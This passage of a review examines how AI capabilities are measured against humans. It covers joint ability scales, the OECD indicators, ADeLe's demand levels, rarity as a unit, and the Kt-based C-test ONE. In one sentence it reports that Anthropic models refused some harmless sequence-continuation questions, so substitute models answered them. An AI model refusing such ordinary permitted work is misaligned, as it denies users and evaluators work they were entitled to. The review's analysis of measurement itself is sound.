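Agreement on individual items within a task was much weaker, with mostly positive but small correlations. Children were comparatively good at addition and bad at fractions, while the models did worst at counting objects in pictures. Tan and colleagues conclude that items may function differently for models and humans, especially in reasoning. Some of the disagreement may be noise or a lack of variation. For example, models scored higher on rotating three-dimensional shapes than flat ones, unlike children, but the scores were close to chance, so this reversal is weak evidence.

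The models' mistakes give some support to a common scale. In mathematics, sentence understanding and reasoning about beliefs, small models' wrong answers resembled those of less able children, and larger models' wrong answers resembled those of more able children. This pattern did not appear in vocabulary or in picture puzzles.

### Audio questions

Kabir, Kurdydyk and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger gap between people and models in *AUDITA*. They assembled 9,690 questions about audio clips, such as naming a film from its music, and tested 18 models and a group of quiz enthusiasts. People answered 32% of the open questions correctly, compared with 9% for the average model. On a joint ability scale, people averaged close to 0 and models averaged between −3.1 and −2.7. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached −1.66, much closer to people than the average model was.

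The order is convincing for the models in the study, but the size of the gap is less convincing. People made only 1,517 guesses, so at least five in six questions had no human answer, and their estimated difficulty depends only on the models' answers. Participants could also choose categories that matched their expertise, whereas models had to answer everything. The joint scale can correct for the difficulty of the questions people chose only if those questions are as difficult for people as for equally able models.

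Other figures also warrant caution. The models averaged 16% on the four-option questions, below the 25% expected from guessing. Kabir and colleagues attribute this to plausible wrong options. However, the models scored only 1.3% when they saw the questions and options without the audio, which suggests that many didn't give a usable choice. If so, part of the gap on the multiple-choice questions reflects a failure to follow the format. Kabir and colleagues also report two human scores for multiple-choice questions about environmental sounds, 86.7% and 35.7%, without explaining the difference.

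### Human groups on the capability index

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to make Epoch AI's index easier to interpret by adding groups of people to it as if they were models. It used the paper's original scale, with WinoGrande at 0.

| Test-taker | Capability |
|---|---|
| Top performer | 4.53 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 |
| GPT-5 (AI model) | 2.81 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (AI model) | 2.54 |
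| Skilled generalist | 1.54 |
| Average human | 0.55 |

To get this sensible order of human groups, the Policy Lab had to remove 8 of the 38 benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense that are easy for people but have been hard for models. With all 38 included, the average human ranked above the domain expert. The index rates a benchmark as difficult if models do badly on it, so ordinary people got a high ability estimate for solving everyday puzzles. Most of those puzzles had no recorded scores for experts, so the fit could not take into account that experts would solve them too. When the Policy Lab filled in plausible scores, most of the expert groups moved above the average human, but the average human's estimated ability still seemed too high.

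Removing benchmarks on which people and models disagree makes a single scale fit better, but it also removes much of the evidence against one. The remaining values rest on little data, since most groups had only two to four scores. The top performer's 4.53 depends on two people, the Olympiad medallist and the best player on the picture-location test GeoBench, and no individual is known to have both skills. The Policy Lab nevertheless forecast that models would reach this level in October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028. That interval is far too narrow if it is meant to include the uncertainty about where top performers belong on the scale.

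A reader of the post objected that models clearly hadn't passed average humans and experts, because these people were still employable. The Policy Lab had cautioned that matching experts on benchmarks doesn't mean replacing them at work, which involves ambiguity, judgement and other people. The objection is therefore mainly to the labels, which make it easy to misread benchmark results as evidence that models can replace workers.

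### One scale or many

Romero and colleagues defend a common scale, arguing that the errors of people and AI are correlated when researchers have a good measure of difficulty. This is their reply to the objection that difficulty may work so differently in the two groups that such a scale is wishful thinking. They cite simple tasks such as addition and anagrams, where a measure of difficulty that predicts human errors also predicts models' errors. METR's finding that models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer is further support.

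According to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, people and AI models have fundamentally different patterns of skills. We can safely assume that a person who solves a doctoral-level chemistry problem can also answer a common-sense question about time or space, but models routinely succeed at the first and fail at the second. *Position* adds that unless we first test for invariance, we can't assume a human test measures the same trait in a model as it does in people.

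Much of this disagreement is about how strong the correlation has to be. Suppose task difficulty for AI has a standard deviation of 2 log-odds, and difficulty for people explains 80% of the variance, roughly the share that human working time explained in METR's data. A typical task would still be about 0.9 log-odds easier or harder for AI than its human difficulty predicts. A model expected to solve it half the time might solve it 29% or 71% of the time.

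If these deviations were unrelated, they would largely cancel in a test of 100 tasks, leaving an error of about 0.09 units. But if the 100 tasks came from four equally common types, such as counting and fractions, and tasks of the same type all deviated by the same amount, the error would be about 0.45 units. Adding more tasks of these types would not reduce it. LEVANTE-bench suggests that deviations do depend on task type. A common scale is therefore more credible within one fairly uniform field, such as METR's software tasks, than across everything that people and models can do.

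*Position* recommends designing separate tests for AI, which would avoid misreading human tests but give up the comparison with people. Researchers can keep a weaker comparison by reporting each type of task separately. A model that does better than a stated group of people on every type also does better on any mixture of those types. In the arithmetic example, neither the person nor the model leads on both types, so "human level" has a definite meaning only for counting and fractions separately.

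## Levels defined by how many people succeed

When people and AI systems have different strengths, we can measure each capability on a separate scale instead of ranking them overall. Several schemes do this with numbered levels. In the simplest schemes, the levels are meant only to put tasks in order of difficulty. A more ambitious scheme is meant to give the levels a unit, based on how many people in the world could do a task.

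### Levels described in words

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, published nine AI Capability Indicators in 2025. They cover areas such as language, social interaction, creativity, vision and handling objects. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, each indicator has five levels, ordered by how difficult they are for AI. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as finding web pages, and level 5 covers everything people can do in that area.

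A rating is the highest level at which AI performs robustly and reliably. A rating of 3 for vision would mean that AI can reliably do what levels 1 to 3 describe, but not yet what level 4 describes. Ratings describe the state of the art as a whole, so a particular system may lack some of these skills. The ratings date from November 2024. For the higher levels, experts often had to estimate AI's performance because no good test existed. Some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, so level 4 on one scale may be more demanding than level 4 on another.

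The levels are supposed to differ in kind, and nobody has measured the distances between them. If AI rises from level 2 to 3 in language and from level 3 to 4 in vision, we can't conclude that it improved equally in both.

*The OECD AI Exposure Measure* has since used the indicators to compare AI's capabilities with those each occupation needs. The result is a "capability gap", which is lower when AI is closer to meeting an occupation's requirements. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* reports gaps of 2.0 for production occupations, 5.8 for legal occupations and 6.4 for community and social service. If the OECD calculates these gaps by subtracting levels and adding up the differences, the order of the occupations can depend on the numbers it gives the levels.

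Suppose AI is at level 2 on every scale. One job requires level 3 on four scales, for a total gap of 4. Another requires level 5, the top level, on a single scale, for a gap of 3, so AI seems closer to the second job. If we relabel the top level as 10, the order of the levels stays the same, but the second job's gap becomes 8 and AI seems closer to the first.

Other uses of the levels need no arithmetic. For example, the OECD suggests that level 5 on all nine scales could be a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. Judging whether AI has met this benchmark requires only that the levels be in order, though the benchmark will be unclear if the level descriptions are.

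### How ADeLe rates tasks and systems

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more detailed scheme called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). It starts from the tasks instead of the systems. Each of its 18 dimensions has a rubric that describes how much a question demands, from level 0 (nothing) to level 5 and above, with three example questions at each level. Eleven dimensions are general capabilities such as logical reasoning, and five are areas of knowledge.

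In one test of social understanding, test-takers predict where Sally will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this test may be at level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A logic puzzle about overlapping groups could be at level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for modelling other minds.

The last two dimensions are atypicality, which is how unlikely a question is to have appeared before, and volume, which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs to answer. Volume accounts for questions that are hard because they contain many easy parts. Someone who gets each simple addition right 95% of the time will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time, even though none of them requires more mathematics than the others.

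GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample of the questions and then agreed on a consensus. Agreement between the consensus and GPT-4o averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that people and the model apply the rubrics similarly, but it isn't evidence that the levels are equally spaced, because raters could agree on every question's level even if the spacing were unequal.

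A system's ability on a dimension is the level at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate it, Zhou and colleagues kept only the questions on which no other demand was higher than the demand on that dimension, so that failures would mostly reflect that dimension. They then fitted a falling logistic curve to the success rates. For knowledge of the natural sciences, this left about 3,800 questions, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3.

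Percent-correct scores depend on the mix of easy and hard questions in a benchmark, and this method largely removes that dependence. Llama scored 62%, but it would have scored below 40% if the benchmark had contained 500 copies of every level 5 question. Its success rate at each level, and therefore its estimated ability, would have stayed the same. Unlike a value on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the estimate also doesn't depend on which other AI systems took the test.

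Ability scores still depend on the spacing of the levels. A system that solves 70% of questions at level 4 and 30% at level 5 has an ability of about 4.5. If we renumber level 5 as level 7, the system's ability becomes about 5.5, and the gap between it and a weaker system grows.

### Predicting success on new questions

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the levels could predict which questions a model would get right. They trained a separate predictor for each of 15 language models, the strongest of which was OpenAI's o1. Each predictor used the 18 demand levels and a 19th number for how hard the answer was to guess. Two other predictors used the text of the question. One was a fine-tuned language model, and the other used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers.

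The table gives the chance that a predictor assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give 0.5. The values are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the stronger ones.

| Questions to predict | Demand levels | Fine-tuned language model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
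| Questions from new tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

Predictions based on the demand levels were about as good as the fine-tuned model's on familiar tasks and clearly better on new benchmarks. Their predicted probabilities were also more accurate, off by about 4 percentage points on new benchmarks compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model. The advantage was smaller for o1, for which the demand levels scored 0.710 on new benchmarks and the fine-tuned model scored 0.704. The fine-tuned model took 300 hours to train on a graphics processor, while the predictor that used demand levels took 4 seconds on a laptop chip.

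These figures come from the preprint of March 2025. *Nature* published the paper in April 2026, according to Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*.

The results are good evidence that the rubrics capture much of what makes questions hard for AI, but not that the steps between levels are equal. The predictor was a random forest, a large set of decision trees made up of tests such as whether the logical reasoning level is above 3. These tests depend only on the order of the levels, so renumbering the levels as 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 500 would leave the predictions unchanged.

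### Rarity as a unit

ADeLe's designers intended more than an order. They describe abilities as lying on a ratio scale. The intended unit is rarity, so that each level up means that a tenth as many people in the world could succeed:

level = −log₁₀(share of people who succeed)

A task that everyone can do is at level 0, a task that 1 person in 10 can do is at level 1, and a task that 1 in 1,000 can do is at level 3. The 10 in the formula is the base. If each level reduced the share of people who succeed fivefold instead, the base would be 5.

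Zhou and colleagues wrote the rubrics with base 10 as a rule of thumb. Romero and colleagues then tried to find out how many people actually succeed at each level. They collected human results on text questions from five sources:

- PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science
- TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science in grades 4 and 8
- ICAR, a public collection of reasoning tests that large online samples have taken
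- UK Biobank, a health study in which adults aged 40 to 69 took a two-minute reasoning test
- ReliabilityBench, a set of 401 questions with results from 189 residents of the US and UK

None of these groups represents the world's population. For example, 19% of the PISA students solved a problem about walking speed and stride length, but the world's population also includes small children and adults who left school decades ago. Romero and colleagues therefore gave language models the question, the answer, the observed success rate and a description of the people tested, and asked them to estimate how many people in a larger group would succeed.

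### Testing the adjustment

Researchers can check these estimates when they know the larger group's results. Romero and colleagues gave five language models the success rate of a subgroup, such as younger participants or students from one country, and asked them to estimate the rate in the full sample.

On ICAR, the language models' estimates were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points, about half the 6.8-point error from using the subgroup's rate without adjustment. Their errors were larger on PISA (9 to 11 points) and TIMSS (12 to 16 points). Unadjusted rates on TIMSS were off by 12.9 points, so the adjustment seems to have helped little or not at all there, although the two figures cover different sets of countries. The language models were also worse at preserving which questions were harder, with estimates that had correlations of 0.53 to 0.71 with the true rates, compared with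 0.83 for the unadjusted rates.

On TIMSS, the correlation was about 0.59 in a cluster of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, and about 0.02 in a cluster that included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues argue that the method fails predictably as cultural distance from the models' training data increases. Most of the world's population lives outside the English-speaking countries where the method worked best.

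Nobody has measured the success rates of the whole world population, so the final step has no such check. On ICAR, Romero and colleagues report average errors for this step of 17 points with the language model DeepSeek v3.1 and 34 points with Grok 3. The two models' estimates must therefore differ by at least about 17 points on average, whatever the errors are measured against.

An average error in percentage points also hides large errors in rarity. If 1% of people can solve a problem and a language model estimates 4%, the estimate is off by only 3 points but puts the problem at level 1.4 instead of 2. The same 3-point error would barely change the level of a problem that half the world can solve.

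### One level on different dimensions

Romero and colleagues used the estimated world rates to compare the rubric levels with rarity. For each dimension, they took the questions on which it was the highest demand or tied for highest, averaged the estimated rarity at each rubric level, and fitted a straight line. The slope gives the base. A slope of 1 means that each additional level divides the number of people who succeed by 10, as intended, and a slope of 0.5 means that it divides the number by about 3.2.

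| Dimension | Fitted base | Reduction in successful people after three levels |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 33,000-fold |
| Attention | 17 | 5,100-fold |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 300-fold |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 130-fold |
| Learning and abstraction | 3.2 | 32-fold |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 5-fold |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 4-fold |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 2-fold |

One level therefore doesn't mean the same thing on every dimension. Suppose a new model gains two levels in comprehension and one in volume. Converted to tenfold steps in rarity, the gains are about 0.4 steps in comprehension and 1.5 in volume, so by this measure volume improved more, even though it rose by fewer levels. Any chart that shows uncorrected levels on all 18 dimensions side by side makes it easy to compare them as if every level were the same size.

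The bases are uncertain because each comes from a line fitted to at most five averages, and those averages depend on a language model's estimates for the world population. For modelling other minds, the fitted slope was negative, which would mean that higher levels are easier for people. Romero and colleagues attribute this to the small number of questions at levels 3 and 4. They propose moving some levels and writing harder questions. These changes would be sensible, but the corrected scales would differ from the ones Zhou and colleagues tested.

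### What kind of scale rarity is

Rarity is easy to defend as a quantity because the share of people who can do a task is one count divided by another, and taking its logarithm doesn't make it less definite. A hundredth as many people can do a level 3 task as can do a level 1 task, and this is true whatever ability turns out to be.

A ratio scale also needs a fixed zero, but Romero and colleagues use two different zeros. One formula puts a task that everyone can do at level 0. The other, which they use to compare rubric levels with success rates, puts it at 0.5. Under the first formula, a task that 1 in 100 people can do is at level 2 and a task that 1 in 10,000 can do is at level 4, so the harder task has twice the level. Under the second, the same tasks are at 2.5 and 4.5, so the ratio is 1.8. The researchers could fix this by choosing one formula.

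They also say that the rubrics are designed so that doubling the demand halves the log-odds of success. This can't hold for a system whose success rate falls from above 50% to below it, since halving a positive number never makes it negative. It also doesn't follow from defining levels by how few people succeed. From level 1 to level 2, the share of people who succeed falls from 10% to 1%, so their log-odds go from −2.2 to −4.6, roughly doubling in magnitude.

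It is harder to say what "twice the level" would mean for ability. We could try combining tasks, as we lay rods end to end to measure length. Suppose 1% of people can do task A and 1% can do task B, so both are at level 2. If the two skills are unrelated, 0.01% of people can do both, and the pair is at level 4, the sum of the two levels. But if the people who can do A are the same people who can do B, the pair is still at level 2. Skills usually go together to some extent, so the pair's level falls between 2 and 4, depending on the tasks.

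The share of people who succeed at one task can also differ from the share who do well across many such tasks. For example, a test might have 100 questions, each about a different small town and answerable only by the 1% of people who live near it. Every question is at level 2. A model that answers half of them has an ability of 2, but it does far better than any person, because nobody answers more than a few. On a test of a single skill, where the same people succeed on every hard question, an ability of 2 would mean being about as good as the best 1 in 100 people.

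### Equal steps in rarity and the example of IQ

IQ tests also turn people's ranks into numbers, but they space the numbers differently. A test publisher finds where a person's raw score ranks among people of the same age and converts that rank into a position on a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Because the conversion creates the bell shape and uses only ranks, squaring every positive raw score would leave everyone's IQ the same. An IQ of 150 therefore doesn't mean one and a half times the ability of an IQ of 100, and a 10-point gap doesn't correspond to a known difference in ability.

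The table compares the two ways of spacing the same ranks. The last column shows men's heights, assuming they follow a bell curve with an average of 175 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm.

| Rarity level | Share of people at or above it | IQ | Height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 119 | 184.0 cm |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 135 | 191.3 cm |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 146 | 196.6 cm |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 156 | 201.0 cm |

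Each step in rarity is the same size, but the steps in height shrink from 7.3 cm to 5.3 cm and then 4.4 cm. We know this because we can measure height with a ruler. For wealth, the steps can grow. If 1 in 10 people in some country have at least $1 million, 1 in 100 have at least $3 million and 1 in 1,000 have at least $9 million, the first step in rarity adds $2 million and the second adds $6 million.

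We have no unit for measuring reasoning ability, so we can't tell whether equal steps in rarity correspond to shrinking, equal or growing steps in ability. If three successive models reach levels 1, 2 and 3, the two gains are equal in rarity, but in IQ points the gain from level 2 to level 3 is about a quarter smaller than the gain from level 1 to level 2. Both scales use the same ranks, so the ranks can't show which description is right.

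Both scales also depend on the reference population. Performance on IQ tests rose in many countries during the 20th century, and publishers adjusted the tests to keep the average at 100. Levels based on rarity can shift too. If better schooling raises the share of people who can solve an algebra problem from 5% to 10%, the problem falls from level 1.3 to level 1.0, and a model that can solve it seems less impressive even though the model hasn't changed. Romero and colleagues point out that the world population includes babies and people with cognitive decline, so "human level" may be easier for AI to reach against the whole world than against healthy, educated adults.

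Fixing the reference date would keep the unit constant. Romero and colleagues ask about people in 2025 in their prompt, and later researchers could keep that year as the reference, just as economists express prices in the money of a fixed year. Those researchers would still need good estimates of what people could do in 2025.

### The metre and the horsepower

Romero and colleagues answer the objection that their scale is arbitrary by pointing out that physical units also began as conventions. French scientists originally defined the metre as one ten-millionth of the distance from the North Pole to the equator. James Watt used the horsepower to express the power of engines in familiar terms, and we can use the same unit for a mill or a light bulb. They also argue that it isn't circular to measure people on a scale that uses people as its reference. We could choose the average human foot as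 a unit of length, then use it to measure both people's feet and tables.

Every scale needs a unit that somebody chooses, so the world population is a reasonable reference even if it is arbitrary. A unit based on it is easier to understand than a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also gives different capabilities a common reference, provided that the estimates of how many people succeed are accurate.

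Defining levels by how many people succeed doesn't establish equal steps in ability, because convention determines the spacing of the scale as well as its unit. Changing from rarity to IQ, or from one reference population to another, can change which of two gaps is larger. By contrast, a table that is twice as long as another in metres is also twice as long in feet, and two one-horsepower engines can together lift the same load twice as fast as one. These facts about length and power held before anyone chose the units.

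Romero and colleagues also cite temperature, which is a better precedent because scientists used thermometers before they could justify treating degrees as equal intervals. Different thermometers were later found to agree. The equivalent for the levels would be a second method of spacing them, independent of rarity, that gave nearly the same intervals.

For some purposes, we want to measure how rare an ability is. If only 1 person in 10,000 can do a task, a company that needs it done will have trouble hiring someone. A model that can do the task reliably relieves that shortage, whether or not its ability is "twice" that of a model limited to tasks that 1 in 100 people can do.

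### Levels beyond the human data

Measuring rare abilities directly requires very large samples. At level 5, 1 person in 100,000 succeeds. About 168,000 people took UK Biobank's reasoning test, so we would expect only one or two of them to solve a level 5 problem. With 189 participants, ReliabilityBench can't measure success rates much below 1 in 189, which is level 2.3.

Multiple-choice questions, which make up all of the ICAR and UK Biobank tests, have an even lower limit. With four options, random guessing gives a 25% success rate, so the observed success rate can't put a question above level 0.6. Researchers can correct for guessing, but they still can't reliably tell whether 1 person in 1,000 knows the answer or 1 in 10,000. Most of the evidence about higher levels must therefore come from the language models' extrapolations.

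Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that their set contains very few good questions above level 5. The best models solved some of the questions rated 5 or above, and some models had estimated abilities beyond 5. These estimates depend heavily on the assumption that success falls to 0% at level 20, which Zhou and colleagues added as an artificial point when fitting the curves and gave half of the total weight. On the intended scale, only 1 person in 100 billion billion could do a level 20 task, and far fewer people than that have ever lived.

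For future systems, Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric that would divide the questions now rated 5 and above into levels from 5 to 10 and beyond. This could extend the ordering, as long as people or models can tell which of two very hard tasks is harder. But the world has about 8 billion people, so a task that only one of them can do is at about level 9.9. A task that nobody can do has no finite level, and two such tasks can't differ in rarity even if one is much harder than the other. To measure AI systems in that range, researchers need a definition of difficulty that doesn't involve counting people.

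## Difficulty measured in bits

We could instead define a task's difficulty as how much searching it takes to find the solution. This definition doesn't depend on how people or other AI systems perform, so testers could in principle rate a task that nobody has solved. It suits problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as finding the rule behind a sequence.

### Kolmogorov complexity and Levin's Kt

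The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. *An architecture for the evaluation of intelligent systems* (2011) gives the example of 101010101010101010, whose complexity in the programming language Lisp is the length of the shortest Lisp program that prints it. A million digits of the same pattern would need only a slightly longer program, while a million random digits would need a program about as long as the digits.

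No general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity. A shorter program that is still running might print the string eventually, and we can't always tell whether it will. The definition also ignores how long the program takes. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin proposed a measure, called Kt, that solves both problems by adding a cost for time:

Kt = the smallest possible value of (program length in bits + log₂ of running time in steps)

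Suppose a 20-bit program solves a problem in 1,024 steps. Since 1,024 is 2^10, the total is 20 + 10 = 30 bits. If no other program does better, Kt is 30. A 24-bit program that finished in 16 steps would lower it to 28. We can compute Kt because, once we have a solution with a total of 30 bits, only a limited number of programs could beat it, and each has a limited number of steps in which to do so.

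Levin also described a universal search, which explains why Kt is related to difficulty. It runs all programs side by side and halves a program's share of the time for every extra bit of length. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps gets about one step in a million, so it finishes after roughly 2^30 (about a billion) steps of searching. Each further bit of Kt doubles the search, so a Kt of 40 bits takes about a trillion steps.

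Kt is an upper bound on a problem's difficulty, up to a constant factor, because this search always finds the solution. But a solver with a better method may find it much sooner.

### The original C-test

In 1998 José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado used Kt to build the C-test, a set of letter series like those in IQ tests. They generated the series with programs in a very simple computer language and based the difficulty of each series on the shortest program they could find for it. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014) explains that they chose Kt over Kolmogorov complexity because it is computable and related to Levin's search.

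Every item had to be "unquestionable", meaning that no other rule of similar length led to a different answer. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, gives the example of a, b, b, c, c. The next letter is c if the rule is to write the nth letter n times, but d if the rule is to write a once and each later letter twice. This item would not qualify unless it showed more letters.

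*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) reports that people took the C-test with "intuitively reasonable results". It also reports the criticism that the test is static, because its problems don't react to what the test-taker does. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe later worked towards an interactive test in *Measuring universal intelligence*.

### A language model as the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the reference machine, the computer or language that runs it. The original C-test used a machine with no knowledge of the world, so a list of the kings and queens of England would have looked almost random. Hernández-Orallo's new version, C-test ONE, uses a language model as the reference machine and descriptions in English as the programs. The main reference machine is Qwen3-14B, a small model with 14 billion parameters.

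A description takes fewer bits if the model assigns it a higher probability. A word with a probability of 1 in 8 takes 3 bits, because 8 is 2^3, and the bits for successive words add up. Running time is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes before it finishes. The test-taker sees the start of the sequence, so the difficulty includes only the missing information.

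A larger model, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, writes the rules. It gets a theme, the number of facts to retrieve and the number of transformations to apply. It then runs each rule several times, and the item is kept only if the results agree. One rule cycles through Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week, so its sequence begins 1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday. The next two tastes are salty and bitter.

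Next, Gemini writes rival rules that match the visible terms but continue differently, and the software adds a few simple ones. The shortest description of the true rule takes 131.5 bits. A rival makes the item questionable if its description is at most 20.6 bits longer, which is the length of the shortest exception clause that Qwen3-14B can express. With five terms visible, a rule that repeats those terms forever takes 138.9 bits, so the item fails. With 13 terms visible, the shortest rival takes 165 bits, so the item passes.

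Finally, Qwen3-14B tried to continue the sequence with various hints. It failed without a hint, and also with "basic tastes" (30.8 bits), because it went back to sweet after the four tastes it had seen. It succeeded with "5 basic tastes" (31.6 bits), using 1,184 tokens. The tokens add 10.2 bits, so the item's difficulty is 41.8 bits.

### Results for twelve models

Hernández-Orallo generated 151 items, of which 51 passed every stage with Qwen3-14B. Twelve AI models then attempted each item three times. They had to give the next five terms with no mistakes.

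| Difficulty in bits | Items | Success, all twelve models | Success, six strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

The rank correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79, with a 95% interval from −0.87 to −0.67. This is strong evidence that the method can order these items by difficulty before any of the tested models has tried them.

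This result is weaker evidence for the theory behind Kt. The time term made almost no difference: the hint's length in bits alone gave a correlation of −0.78. Counting the characters in Gemini's original rule gave −0.68, and the data don't clearly distinguish Kt from some of the simpler measures of complexity. Kt had a clearer advantage over the character count with another reference machine, Phi-4-reasoning, where Kt gave −0.72 and the character count gave −0.36.

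As in ADeLe, a model's ability is the difficulty at which its fitted success curve crosses 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, at about 160 bits, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at about 150. Substitute models answered some of the questions the Anthropic models refused, so the Anthropic results are partly those of other models. For Claude Fable 5.1, substitutes gave roughly two-fifths of the answers.

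For the ten models that have both, the rank correlation between these abilities and the Epoch Capabilities Index was +0.76. The index uses very different tests, so the correlation suggests that continuing sequences draws on more than a narrow skill. Ten models are too few to say how closely the two scales agree.

### Items beyond the strongest model

Hernández-Orallo also asked whether a weak model could certify problems that much stronger models can't solve. For GPT-5.6 Sol, he reports a "supra-intelligence window" from 190 to 380 bits. The window begins where the fitted curve predicts success on fewer than one in three attempts and ends at the hardest certified item.

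The window is 190 bits wide but contains only ten items. GPT-5.6 Sol was correct on 27% of its attempts at them and solved two of the ten on most attempts. With so few items, the share of such items it could solve might be anywhere from 3% to 56%. Five of the ten, including one that combines the colours of snooker balls with six steps of arithmetic, were never solved by any of the twelve models. So Qwen3-14B can certify some items that are too hard for the best models tested, but there is little evidence for a wide, evenly measured range above those models.

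The window also depends on the reference machine. With Phi-4-reasoning, it shrinks to 178–187 bits. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, there is no window, because the hardest certified item is at 190 bits and the curve for GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't fall below one third until 283 bits.

### Changing the reference machine

In theory, the choice of machine matters little for long programs, because it changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, the length of a program that lets one machine simulate the other. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* adds that Kt also requires that the machines can simulate each other without slowing down too much. But the simulating program could easily be longer than the description of any item in C-test ONE.

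*A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity* (2020) argues that in practice the choice of machine seems to matter much less than it could in theory, unless somebody deliberately picks a bad one. C-test ONE supports this for rankings, since the twelve models ranked in nearly the same order under all three reference machines, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.99.

The difficulty of an individual item, however, can differ a lot between models. One sequence takes the names of the months, reverses them, keeps the first three letters and adds the month's number (yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5). Its difficulty is 50 bits for Qwen3-14B, 114 for Qwen3-8B and 128 for Phi-4-reasoning. Qwen3-14B needed only the hint "Month names reversed", while the other two needed the whole rule. Which of two items is harder can also depend on the model. One item has a difficulty of 66 bits for Qwen3-14B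 and 8 for Phi-4-reasoning, while another has a difficulty of 12 bits for Qwen3-14B and 103 for Phi-4-reasoning.

The values are also upper bounds, because the pipeline tries only a few hints for each item. For the months, it never ran "Months reversed", which takes 1.5 fewer bits than the hint it selected and would probably have worked. The errors can be much larger when the reference machine lacks common knowledge. Two of the ten hardest items got high values because their descriptions had to spell out lists, such as the days of the week or the colours of the rainbow. The six strongest models solved these two items on most attempts.

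The unquestionability check can also miss a rival pattern. In one item, the models reasonably continued the nursery rhyme "Mary had a little lamb" instead of the intended pattern. Hernández-Orallo found three such items among the 51. Excluding them would strengthen the correlation to −0.84, but he kept them, which avoids selecting items for their fit after seeing the results.

### The claim to a ratio scale

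In an appendix on measurement scales, Hernández-Orallo argues that bits form a ratio scale because they have an absolute zero and can be added. He contrasts them with abilities in item response theory, whose scale researchers can stretch without changing any prediction. One real advantage of his test is that the spacing of the items comes from outside the test-takers' answers, as it does when METR uses human working time, so nobody can adjust it afterwards to fit the results.

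But difficulty doesn't add up the way lengths do. Suppose two unrelated problems each have a 20-bit solution that runs for 1,024 steps, so each has a Kt of 30. Putting the two programs together gives about 40 bits, and the running time of 2,048 steps adds 11 more, so the Kt of the pair is about 51 instead of 60. If we can check each solution separately, we need only two searches of 2^30 steps, which total 2^31 steps, or 31 bits.

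We also have to choose between counting bits and counting steps. GPT-5.6 Sol's ability of 160 bits is about twice Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 77 bits, but the corresponding searches differ by a factor of 2^83, or about 10^25. Both comparisons describe the same results. Each additional bit doubles the maximum number of search steps, but we can't tell from this whether ability is proportional to the bits or to the steps.

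The models don't do anything like this search either. GPT-5.6 Sol was limited to 16,000 tokens (about 2^14) per answer and still solved about half of the items near 160 bits, so it must have used clues in the sequences to skip almost all of the 2^160 steps. How much a solver can skip varies between items. A rule based on a hash function, which scrambles its input so that nobody can easily work backwards, may take only a line to state but leave no clues, while another rule with the same Kt may be obvious from the first few terms. Hernández-Orallo notes that no hash functions got into the test, because Qwen3-14B can't compute them, but two items with equal bits can still differ greatly in difficulty.

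The correlations of −0.79 and +0.76 use only ranks, so they can't show whether abilities are on a ratio scale. Hernández-Orallo also compared the abilities measured with three reference machines. On a ratio scale, changing the machine should multiply all abilities by the same number. Abilities measured with Qwen3-8B were about 1.46 times those measured with Qwen3-14B, and straight lines fitted between the three machines' results passed close to zero. This supports a common zero, although the two weakest models were near zero on every machine and so pulled the lines towards it. Without them, the result was similar but less certain.

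Even perfect agreement among the three machines would not settle whether the intervals are equal, because their scales would still be proportional if all three exaggerated the difficulty of long rules in the same way. Hernández-Orallo suggests a more independent test of whether ability in bits rises steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used to train and run the models. He presents his own check as preliminary, and nobody else appears to have published a test of the claim or a reply to the paper.

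### Other tasks and other test-takers

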